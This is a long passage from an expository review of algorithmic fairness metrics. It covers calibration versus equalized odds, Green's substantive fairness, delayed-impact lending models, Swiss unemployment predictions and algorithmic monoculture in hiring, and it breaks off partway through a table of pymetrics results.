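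The difference between the luck egalitarian and Rawlsian colleges supports the critique of the metrics. Both admit the same students, so any metric an auditor calculates from their admissions records will be the same for both. Yet Alice has a better chance of success at the college that gives her tutoring and a scholarship. At the other, she will probably have to work much harder than Bob to do equally well.

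However, the doctrines correspond only loosely to the metrics. The 2021 paper listed demographic parity and equalized odds as ways to put Rawls's principle into practice, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. By 2022, the same researchers had moved equalized odds to formal-plus and decided that no metric for a single decision could express Rawls's principle. They also criticized *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) for interpreting such metrics as special cases of equal opportunity. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) accepts that metrics cannot cover the extra support and education that Rawls's principle demands, but suggests using several metrics for different aspects of the ideal.

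The two substantive doctrines are also hard to apply. Treating Alice and Bob as equally talented because they have the same rank assumes that talent is distributed alike in both groups. The example stipulates this, but a real college would have to guess. The 2021 paper itself expresses doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstances. It describes a talented child in a circus family who enjoys acrobatics, so her family trains her, which leads her to practise more. Nobody can say how much of her eventual skill is due to effort and how much to her family.

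They also conceded that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been in other circumstances. As a compromise, they described a law firm that considers only certified paralegals, chooses by lottery which of them to interview, and trains those it hires. The firm gets the skills it needs, and applicants with modest records get a chance to improve them.

### An accurate score with unequal error rates

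Formal-plus is meant to correct tests that underrate a group. But an accurate score can also produce unequal error rates, as Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out, so unequal error rates do not show that a test underrates a group. Suppose a test gives each of the 2,000 applicants in the running example a score of either 0.75 or 0.25.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would do the job well |
|---|---|---|---|
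| A | 0.75 | 700 | 525 |
| A | 0.25 | 300 | 75 |
| B | 0.75 | 100 | 75 |
| B | 0.25 | 900 | 225 |

The score is perfectly calibrated. In both groups, three quarters of the people who score 0.75 would do well, as would one quarter of those who score 0.25. But if the employer hires everyone who scores 0.75, the true positive rate is 87.5% for group A (525 of 600) and 25% for group B (75 of 300). The false positive rates are 44% for group A and 4% for group B.

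Bonus points would make these predictions worse. For every good worker the employer gained by raising group B's low scores, it would also hire three poor ones. The points would make sense if 60% of the low scorers in group B would do well, but then the score would no longer be calibrated. If a group's members do better than others with the same score, that shows the test underrates them, and this is what calibration checks. Arif Khan and colleagues attach calibration to the formal doctrine, although it is the better test of the fault that formal-plus corrects.

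A defender of their scheme could point out that good workers in group B get lower scores than good workers in group A, and lose jobs as a result. That is a reason to look for a better test, but it does not show that this one marks group B down, and Fishkin's remedy is for tests that mark a group down.

Their two real examples have the same weakness. They say that the SAT underestimates the college potential of less privileged students, and they reproduce a chart of SAT math scores by race. The chart shows a gap in scores, but to show underestimation they would need to compare the college results of students with equal scores. They also treat ProPublica's findings on COMPAS as a formal-plus complaint that the program overestimated black defendants' risk. But the black and white defendants it rated high risk reoffended at similar rates, at least according to police records.

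Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal. Hedden (2021) argued this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with an example about coin tosses. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, each person has a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and the algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. Suppose half the coins in one room land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in a second room the figures are 60% and 40%. Half of all tosses land heads in both rooms. The true positive rate is 90% in the first room and 60% in the second, even though the algorithm makes the best possible predictions and applies the same rule to every coin.

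Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but neither constitute nor guarantee it. His conclusion is about predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. His example is also simpler than real life, because the chance that a coin lands heads is a known fact about that coin, while an employer estimates an applicant's chance of success from other people's records, which may be biased.

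Predictive parity fits the formal doctrine no better. Suppose an employer has accurate scores and hires people from group A who have at least a 50% chance of doing well, but requires 55% from group B. This breaks the formal doctrine, because an applicant with a 52% chance gets the job only if they belong to group A. If most recruits from group A far exceed their threshold and most from group B barely exceed theirs, 90% of group A's recruits might succeed, compared with 65% of group B's. An observer who expected predictive parity would conclude that the employer had favoured group B. *Appearing unfair in the wrong direction*, an essay about hiring on an alien planet, warns of cases like this, in which a process seems to favour a disadvantaged group while being unfair to it.

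### Base rates as a proxy for life chances

Arif Khan and colleagues also interpret the impossibility results in moral terms, treating predictive parity as a way to reward past performance and equal error rates as a way to estimate future performance fairly. They argue that a contest cannot do both if people have not had fair life chances, and they take this as a reason to stop concentrating on single decisions.

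Both metrics use the same decisions and the same target, so the distinction between past and future has no mathematical basis. If anything, predictive parity sounds more like the one about the future, since it concerns how recruits turn out.

The impossibility results also don't depend on why base rates differ. The proofs in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* and in Chouldechova's paper would apply equally to groups that nobody considers disadvantaged. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, use shoe size as an example of a difference for which unequal base rates may not matter. If people with large feet repaid loans slightly more often, an imperfect lender could not satisfy both metrics for large and small feet, but this would hardly prove that people with small feet had been denied a fair start. Biased records can also make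 base rates look unequal when the groups are equally qualified. To infer unfair life chances from unequal base rates, one must also assume that the groups would have had equal base rates if everyone had had a fair chance. That may be very plausible for race and sex, but it is a claim about society that needs evidence about schools, wealth and discrimination.

The conflict also depends on how strict the metrics are. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose spanning, a weaker relative of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Switching from calibration to spanning removes the impossibility without making life chances any fairer.

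The warrior society shows that a contest can satisfy fairness metrics even when life chances are extremely unfair. Its contest selects exactly the children who are strong enough, so it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, and the impossibility result does not apply.

Arif Khan and colleagues treat base rates as a "proxy" for life chances. Their example is the share of female applicants who receive a job offer, but that is a selection rate, not a base rate in the sense the proofs require. An employer could equalize offers by hiring 400 people from each group, without improving anyone's schooling. The conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds would remain, because it depends on how many people in each group would do the job well.

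Even with the right definition, the proxy is weak. Base rates among applicants could be equal because only the most confident members of one group apply, or because that group's members had to work twice as hard to qualify. An auditor can also infer little about a person's other options from the base rate for one job. Base rates can be calculated from the same eight counts as the error rates, so the proxy leaves out much the same information as the metrics that Arif Khan and colleagues criticize.

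They need a proxy because nobody has a direct measure of life chances, and Fishkin doubts that there could be one. *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) explains why. In a society with many ways of life, people want different things, so there is no common scale for comparing their opportunities. Comparison would be easier if everyone wanted the same few positions, but then everyone would be in the same competition, and rich families would have an even greater advantage. Fishkin concludes that societies should open up more paths instead of trying to make opportunities equal. Arif Khan and colleagues therefore use his three domains to support a goal that he considers out of reach.

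These problems weaken their reading of the theorems more than their main complaint, because the "before" and "after" problems do not depend on any impossibility result. Group comparisons may also still be useful evidence. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that structural injustice is hard to detect one person at a time, and that comparing groups makes its patterns easier to find.

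### Green's case against isolated decisions

Green (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Arif Khan and colleagues treat the impossibility results as a sign of unfair life chances, while Green argues that the results seem to block fairness only because researchers study decisions in isolation, an approach he calls "formal algorithmic fairness".

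Green describes two common reactions to the results. Some people defend one metric as the right one. Northpointe did this when it argued that COMPAS scores meant the same for black and white defendants. Others use the mathematics to make the trade-offs between metrics explicit, so that officials can choose openly. Green objects that both groups take the rest of the system for granted, because they assume that a judge can only release or detain a defendant and that the only thing to improve is how the judge chooses.

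Green's main argument concerns a perfect risk assessment. Such a tool would satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, so the conflict between them would disappear. In Broward County, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, it would label exactly those shares high risk. If judges detained everyone with that label, they would still jail a larger share of black defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, beyond any bias in policing. In his view, using the perfect tool would punish black communities for conditions others unjustly imposed on them, while appearing fair.

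*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) connects this argument with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. Housing policy and economic exclusion have raised crime rates in some minority neighbourhoods, and an algorithm that sends more police there because of those rates can add a second injustice to the first. The paper also discusses Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's view that the moral importance of a gap in error rates depends on how much background injustice the disadvantaged group suffers. On this view, the same gap is worse in a more unjust society, and an auditor cannot judge how bad it is from the error rates alone.

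Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps. The first is to ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual metrics are appropriate. Otherwise, the second step is to look for reforms outside the decision itself. The third is to ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms, and Green expects that it often won't.

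He proposes two kinds of reform, drawing on Anderson, Fishkin and the legal scholar Martha Minow. The "relational response" reduces the differences between groups before the decision. In college admissions, this could mean funding schools more equally and widening the definition of academic performance. The "structural response" reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them, for example by creating more ways to live well without a degree.

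For pretrial detention, the relational response includes better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which Green says reduce crime. The structural response includes detaining fewer people and offering high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Green reports that several places stopped detaining people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites research that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. This evidence is encouraging for minor cases, but it does not settle what a judge should do with someone accused of serious violence.

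Algorithms would have a smaller role than they do now. Green suggests using them to clear old criminal records faster or to identify people who need help.

### Changing the base rates or the stakes

Green's title promises an escape from the impossibility of fairness, and his two responses achieve it to different degrees. The relational response can remove the conflict between metrics by making base rates equal, and even narrowing the gap between them reduces the conflict. Suppose better schools raised group B's base rate from 30% to 45%, while the employer kept a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The gap in selection rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 9. The share of group B's recruits who did well would rise from 63% to 77%, closer to group A's 86%.

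The structural response reduces the harm caused by the conflict without resolving it. It works best where officials can treat everyone better, for example by replacing jail with support. But if 1,000 people apply for 100 good jobs, 900 will be turned away however humane the system is, and the employer still has to decide how to choose. Creating other good jobs would make rejection less painful, but an employer cannot do that alone.

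Another difficulty is that school reform takes years to affect job applications, while employers and judges have to make decisions now. Green's method gives them little help in choosing a metric in the meantime. He admits that it provides no precise plan, that many desirable reforms will not be achievable soon, and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in that judgement. He also accepts that equality must sometimes give way to other values, such as liberty.

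Later work examines how achievable equal base rates are. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, argues that people can make fairness possible by working together to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. He distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, from soft ones, such as money and political will. No hard constraint keeps base rates unequal. He thinks base rates are easier to equalize within a small population than across a whole country, and that something infeasible today may become feasible later. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) builds on Green's account with a model of when such reforms can eliminate differences in base rates.

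Erman and colleagues reply that what is feasible does not determine what fairness requires. Almost any ideal is achievable if the population is small enough, so success in one carefully chosen place may not mean much. A model that covers more people, with somewhat unequal base rates, might do more for fairness in society as a whole. They also warn against lowering moral aims to fit present politics, since people once considered the abolition of slavery and votes for women impossible. Where base rates cannot be made equal, they argue, a predictive model that fails one of the metrics may still be the most just option, but only a moral analysis of the particular case can show whether it is.

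## What a decision does to later chances

Better schools can narrow a gap in base rates, but hiring and lending decisions also change base rates. A job gives people experience, and a loan can lead to a successful business or to years of debt. An employer that satisfies the same metric every year may therefore have a different pool of applicants each time.

### Two rounds of hiring

Suppose that after each round of hiring, a group's base rate rises by one tenth of its selection rate. The one tenth is chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured. This could happen if recruits taught friends and relatives what they learned, so that one more member of the group became able to do the job for every ten hired. Suppose also that the employer keeps a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds in every round.

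| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate at the start | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Selection rate in round one | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| Base rate after round one | 65.6% | 33.8% | 31.8 points |
| Selection rate in round two | 59.4% | 40.3% | 19.1 points |
| Base rate after round two | 71.5% | 37.8% | 33.7 points |

The base-rate gap grows even if the employer satisfies equalized odds in every round. Under equalized odds, the selection gap is 0.6 times the base-rate gap, and each round adds a tenth of the selection gap to the base-rate gap, so the base-rate gap grows by 6% per round. With a perfect predictor, it would grow by 10%. Equalized odds still slows the growth compared with the employer's original single threshold, which had unequal error rates and would have widened the gap to 33.1 points after one round.

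Under demographic parity, both base rates rise by the same amount and the gap stays at 30 points. If the employer hired 47% of each group, for example, the base rates would be 64.7% and 34.7% after one round. The employer would have to hire a larger share of group B than of group A to narrow the gap.

The gap would shrink under a different assumption about who benefits. Suppose half of the recruits who cannot do the job learn it through working, and nobody else's ability changes. Under equalized odds, the employer hires 80 people from group A who cannot do the job and 140 from group B. The base rates rise to 64% and 37%, the gap falls to 27 points, and each later round removes another tenth of the remaining gap. With a perfect predictor, the gap would stay at 30 points, because the employer would never hire anyone who still had to learn the job.

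The employer's first-round records are identical under both assumptions, so an auditor who calculates the metrics from them cannot tell whether the gap is about to grow or shrink.

### When a loan lowers a credit score

Both assumptions imply that being selected never hurts anyone, which is often false for loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, founded much of the research on this problem with a model of a single round of lending. In their main example, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score and a borrower who defaults loses 150. A rejected applicant's score stays the same. If ρ is the chance of repaying, the expected change from a loan is:

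75 × ρ − 150 × (1 − ρ)

This is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. The bank's threshold is higher. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money on average only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that maximizes profit will then lend only to people whose scores are expected to rise, so its lending cannot lower any group's expected average score.

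In an invented example, a group has five equal bands of borrowers, and the bank starts with the safest band and then lends more widely.

| Share of the group with a loan | Chance of repaying in the last band added | Expected change per loan in that band | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | +66 | +13.2 |
| 40% | 84% | +39 | +21.0 |
| 60% | 72% | +12 | +23.4 |
| 80% | 48% | −42 | +15.0 |
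| 100% | 28% | −87 | −2.4 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of the last column against the first the outcome curve. It rises from zero, reaches a peak and then falls. The group's average score improves where the curve is above zero, stays the same where it crosses zero, and declines where it is below zero. They call a decline "active harm", and they use "relative harm" for when a group does worse than it would under a profit-maximizing bank. That bank would lend to 40% of this group, for an average gain of 21 points. Lending to 80% still raises the average, but by only 15 points, so it causes relative harm. Lending to 60% is better for the group than lending to 40% or 80%.

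Demographic parity can push a bank too far along this curve. The bank chooses the most profitable common lending rate, which will be close to the most profitable rate for the majority if the disadvantaged group is small. At a 90% lending rate, the average gain in the invented group would fall to about 6 points. Above roughly 97%, the group's average score would decline.

The equal-opportunity metric can cause the same kind of harm. It is safer than demographic parity in some settings, for example when one group's scores are lower but equally spread, and a loan would benefit most of that group's above-average members. In other settings, the equal-opportunity metric does harm while parity helps. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule for which gives better results.

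The equal-opportunity metric can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never does this when a profit-maximizing bank would lend to a smaller share of that group than of the other. Suppose 30% of a poor group are almost certain to repay and the rest are almost certain to default. A profit-maximizing bank lends to nearly all the good borrowers in this group. In a richer group, where good and bad risks are harder to tell apart, it may lend to a larger share of people but turn down a larger share of the good borrowers. To make the true positive rates equal, the bank may have to turn down some of the poor group's good borrowers.

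### Results from the 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on black and white borrowers in the 2003 credit score data that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. The equal-opportunity metric did not, and it affected that group much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither metric lowered the group's average. At that ratio, a bank expects to profit only from people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it refuses many people whose scores a loan would probably raise, and a metric that makes it lend more can help them.

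The case for the metrics is also stronger if the bank's scores underestimate how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay. The bank then lends too little to that group, so a rule that raises lending is more likely to help.

The study uses real scores but does not show what happened to real borrowers. It assumes the 75- and 150-point changes, and that a refusal does not lower an applicant's score. Its results are also averages. In the invented group, lending to the safest 40% raises the average score, even though a tenth of those borrowers default and lose 150 points each. The study tests demographic parity and the equal-opportunity metric, but not full equalized odds.

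Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it can while limiting its loss of profit to a fixed amount. This avoids loans that are likely to hurt the borrower, but the bank must be able to predict a loan's effect. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a learning algorithm that applies its fairness constraint to the delayed effect itself. They proved that the algorithm's chance of returning an unfair model is below a limit the user sets. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), such methods estimate the delayed effect from the outcomes of earlier decisions, so they need records that a new lender will not have.

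### Repeated lending

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model from one round to many, as Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. A simulated bank repeatedly chose thresholds, made loans and updated borrowers' scores. One version of the bank maximized profit, and the other also had to satisfy the equal-opportunity metric in every round.

The bank that satisfied the metric sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. That group received significantly more loans, but more defaults followed, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. Srinivasan points out that the metric looks harmful if we measure people's welfare by their credit scores and helpful if we measure it by their access to loans. The simulation cannot show which measure is better. A loan that someone fails to repay may still have paid for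 an urgent operation, or it may have left them worse off in every way.

The simulation also showed that true positive rates can be equal in every round but unequal overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of good borrowers from either group in a year of easy credit and 50% in a year of tight credit. Group A has 400 good borrowers in the easy year and 200 in the tight one, while group B has 100 and 200. Over the two years, the bank approves 70% of group A's good borrowers and 60% of group B's.

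| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved in the easy year | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Good borrowers approved in the tight year | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Good borrowers approved over both years | 420 of 600 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |

An auditor would find no gap by checking each year separately but a ten-point gap by pooling the two years. The metric does not specify which period to use, so someone has to choose it.

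*FairSense* (2025) simulates lending, scores that predict a patient's risk from opioids, and predictive policing to examine how long-term fairness depends on the decision rule and on other settings, such as how much profit the bank makes. In the policing simulation, the share of crime that police discover outside the "hot spots" had a large effect on long-term fairness. *FairSense* acknowledges that its results are only as accurate as its model of the environment. A simulation that leaves out a recession or a new competitor will not predict how borrowers will fare if either occurs.

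### Incentives to become qualified

People may also change their behaviour when they expect a different decision. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen modelled a labour market in which workers pass through a temporary market before reaching a permanent one. According to Liu and colleagues, Hu and Chen proposed requiring demographic parity only in the temporary market, and proved that this can lead to a fair long-run balance in the permanent one. Liu and colleagues compare this approach to economic arguments for affirmative action. The proof supports a temporary quota for entry-level jobs if real workers respond as the model assumes.

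VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 study that compared two effects. The "leg-up" effect is that a favourable decision helps people become qualified, as when a job provides training. The "lack of motivation" effect is that people who expect to be accepted anyway have less reason to become qualified. The researchers found that a fairness constraint helps only when the leg-up effect is stronger. When it is weaker, they recommend adding measures to maintain people's motivation. An employer would need to know which effect is stronger among its own applicants, and this could differ between a skilled trade and a warehouse job.

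Rejection can also discourage people from applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated loan applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how lenders treat their peers. Error rates leave out people who do not apply, so they may look fine while fewer and fewer people from one group ask for a loan.

In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) propose "dynamic fairness modelling", which requires decision makers to state openly their ethical goal, their metric, and the medium-term or long-term effects they expect. They apply it to European efforts to get more women onto company boards. A quota may fail the equal-opportunity metric today if more men than women are qualified. A defender could still argue that the quota will lead more women to seek and gain the relevant experience, and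 critics could later check whether it did.

### When lenders gain from fairer rules

Lenders often treat fairness as a cost, and on a fixed set of past applicants it usually is. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether a fairer rule could leave both lender and applicants better off once the decisions had changed people's scores. They simulated 500,000 black and white applicants using the 2003 credit data. Repayment again added 75 points and default subtracted 150, but a refusal now subtracted 50.

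The lender gained when it accepted more black applicants without rejecting more white ones. It lost little at first on applicants just below its profit threshold, and those who repaid came back with higher scores. Lowering the threshold for black applicants from about 655 to 580 left the lender no worse off in the next round. When repayment raised scores by more, the lender could lower the threshold further.

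The result was different when the lender aimed for equal rejection rates, which is demographic parity. It also raised the threshold for white applicants, to about 700 in some cases, and lost more by refusing reliable white borrowers than it gained from the new black borrowers. It did best in the next round by ignoring fairness. The harm came from levelling down, which is the objection Mittelstadt and colleagues raised.

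Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's score, which makes loans look better for applicants than they do in Liu and colleagues' model. If a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, a loan is the better option, on average, for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying, compared with 67% if a refusal has no effect. Valdrighi and colleagues describe their assumptions about scores as stylized. To find out whether real applicants gain, a researcher would have to measure what a refusal does to them.

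A lender can also appear to improve because its customers are doing worse. In another simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. The lender measured its success by accuracy, which counts refusing a good borrower as a mistake. As it accepted more black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores dropped. In the next round it correctly refused many of these people, so its accuracy went up.

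Fairness measures can have the same flaw. Valdrighi and colleagues studied a measure, related to the equal-opportunity metric, that counts the qualified people a lender refuses. If refusals damage people's prospects badly enough, some of them stop being qualified and the count falls. In hiring, a good worker who is turned away and loses her skills while unemployed is no longer counted.

### Predicting long-term unemployment in Switzerland

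Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, studied predictions that job centres can use to decide who gets training. They used records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Of these people, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed (out of work for a continuous year), a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

Zezulka and Genin first estimated how each of six programs affected each person's risk of long-term unemployment. Vocational training and computer courses reduced that risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search programs slightly increased it. Zezulka and Genin then built three versions of a risk score, one with no fairness constraint, one constrained towards demographic parity and one constrained towards the equal-opportunity metric. In the main simulation, the people with the highest scores chose first,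 and each got the most effective program that still had a place.

| Simulated policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| No fairness constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Equal-opportunity metric | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| No fairness constraint, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal-opportunity metric, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

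Enforcing the metric kept the gap open because women were at higher risk. Among people who would become long-term unemployed, the unconstrained score identified a larger share of women than of men, by 17 percentage points. Under the metric, this difference is unfair. But people with high scores got help, so the difference gave women more places on the best programs. The constraint made women's scores more like men's, which underestimated women's risk and divided the places about equally. Demographic parity also led to larger gaps than the unconstrained score.

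Men did slightly better with the constraint than without it, and both groups did better under every policy in the table than they had in 2003. But the constraint kept the extra help from going where it was needed most, much as equal treatment rates would have in the example of the disorder that affects more green children.

Under an Austrian proposal, officials would instead give priority to people with middling risk scores and offer little support to those at the highest risk, on the theory that training them wastes money. Zezulka and Genin simulated this policy without fairness constraints and found it no more efficient than putting the highest-risk people first. The overall rate of long-term unemployment was the same, and the gender gap was slightly larger, at 3.4 points.

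Successful help also changes a score's measured fairness. Suppose a score correctly predicts that a woman will be out of work for a year without help, the job centre trains her because of that prediction, and she finds a job. Her case now counts as a false positive. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a score which satisfies equalized odds before officials use it will violate the metric afterwards, because the new decisions change the outcomes. A job centre that recalculated the error rates a year later might conclude that its score had become unfair, even though the rates had changed because the training worked.

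### Evidence from real lives

The Swiss study is closer to real life than the lending simulations because it used records of real people, programs and periods of unemployment, but the policies it compared were hypothetical. Zezulka and Genin estimated what would have happened if the job centres had assigned people differently, which requires the records to contain everything that influenced both the original assignments and the results. They also assumed that a program would work as well with five times as many places, which is false if a course mainly helps its graduates take jobs that other applicants would have got. In the main simulation, they assumed that caseworkers always know which program suits each person best. They did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects of the programs, so the difference between gaps of 3.2 and 4.1 points is less certain than the explanation for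 it.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has improved the models more than the evidence. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) analyses how decisions affect people's qualifications over time, and argues that short-term and long-term fairness can sometimes be reconciled. It also cites earlier work in which banning the direct use of group membership made long-term fairness harder to achieve. This could be a problem for American employers, who face such bans. *FairSense* and the study by Valdrighi and colleagues both simulate what happens after a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* includes work on a system built with Allegheny County's Department of Human Services to direct rental assistance to people who need it. The system's purpose is to distribute help well, not to test how demographic parity or equalized odds affects people's later chances.

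None of these studies followed people for years after a lender or employer adopted one of the metrics. Zezulka and Genin suggest designing policies so that researchers can evaluate them afterwards, for example by making some assignments at random. A job-centre agency could use the constrained score in a randomly chosen half of its offices and the unconstrained score in the rest, then compare how many women and men had found work a year later. A bank would find this harder, because it would also have to keep track of the people it refused.

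## When many employers use the same algorithm

A person rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, so the harm of a rejection depends partly on what other employers decide. Demographic parity and equalized odds measure one employer's decisions at a time, so several employers can each satisfy both metrics while all rejecting the same people.

### Three employers and one model

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three employers, and each employer rejects 41.8% of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this average rejection rate in data from one vendor of hiring software. If the three decisions are independent, about 73 people get three rejections (0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 7.3%). If the employers share one model and one threshold, they all reject the same 418 people.

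| Employers that accept the applicant | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 people | 418 people |
| One | 305 people | 0 people |
| Two | 425 people | 0 people |
| All three | 197 people | 582 people |

The employers accept the same number of applications in both columns, and each employer's selection rates and error rates can be identical. The difference appears only when someone links each applicant's records across employers, and no single employer has all of those records.

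A shared model can also widen the gap between groups in the share of good workers whom every employer rejects. The employer in the running example had true positive rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B. If three such employers decided independently, 0.8% of group A's good workers and 6.4% of group B's would be rejected by all three. If they shared a model, they would all reject the same people, so the figures would be 20% and 40%. The gap would grow from under 6 percentage points to 20.

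A shared algorithm may leave more good workers with no acceptances even if it is more accurate. Suppose three employers replace independent methods that each find 60% of good workers with a shared model that finds 90%. Good workers then get 2.7 acceptances on average instead of 1.8, but the share who get none rises from 6.4% to 10%.

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and "systemic rejection" when every decision maker a person applies to turns them down. The conditions for monoculture exist in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

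Fully independent decisions are unrealistic, and they would not be ideal either. Every bus company will reject an applicant who cannot drive, whatever software it uses, so systemic rejection is not always a sign of a problem.

### What makes a bottleneck severe

Fishkin's theory of equal opportunity offers a way to judge when it is. He calls a requirement a bottleneck if people must meet it to reach a wide range of opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it is both strict (an absolute bar rather than a mild preference) and pervasive (required for a large share of the paths to good jobs and other valued roles). One employer's eccentric test may be strict, but it is not pervasive, because applicants can apply elsewhere.

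Fishkin separately asks whether a bottleneck is legitimate or arbitrary, which for a hiring requirement depends mostly on how well it predicts performance. Speaking English is a severe bottleneck in the United States but often a legitimate one, since many jobs require it. Fishkin would let employers consider it, but he would also help more people through the bottleneck with language lessons and open more ways around it with jobs that do not need English. He thinks people should have such routes even if it is their own fault that they are stuck.

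The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman applied this kind of reasoning to algorithms. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is foolish, but they argue that it does not wrong the people it excludes, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. If many employers screened applicants with software that had a similar quirk, some people would lose access to a large part of the job market for no good reason. Creel and Hellman object to the scale of the exclusion more than to its arbitrariness. In their view, even an accurate algorithm may be hard to justify if it shuts the same people out of nearly all opportunities.

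Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, go further and argue that reducing severity should usually come before improving legitimacy. They want no set of algorithms to severely limit access to opportunity. Having many vendors is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They imagine a rich society with a single algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. Nearly everyone there has repeated chances, despite the monopoly. Conversely, dozens of vendors might train their models on similar data and all favour the same small group.

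A severe bottleneck can exclude people who do not share a race or sex. Jain and colleagues give the example of software that rejects résumés with employment gaps. A person who stopped work to care for a child could be rejected by every employer that uses it, and a comparison of racial groups might show nothing unusual.

Their priority rule is hard to apply without knowing how strict and pervasive an algorithm is. They suggest measuring how often deployed models reject the same people, which requires data from many employers.

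### The pymetrics data

Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, obtained such data from the vendor pymetrics. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the employers were in North America, and just over half had annual revenues above $5 billion. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the study but could not veto it.

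Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. It was therefore trained to detect resemblance to current employees, which may or may not correspond to good performance.

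The study counts "not recommended" as a rejection. This is reasonable for most of these positions, which received 2,404 applications on average, far more than recruiters could read. But it is still an assumption, because the data do not show whom the employers interviewed or hired. Some clients also saw finer grades than yes or no. In earlier research on smaller applicant pools, people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

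### Disparities that pooling hides

When the researchers pooled all the applications, the recommendation rate was 52.5% for black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, who had the highest rate of the four main groups. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis of pooled data.

The guideline is meant for individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

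| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 30.70% |
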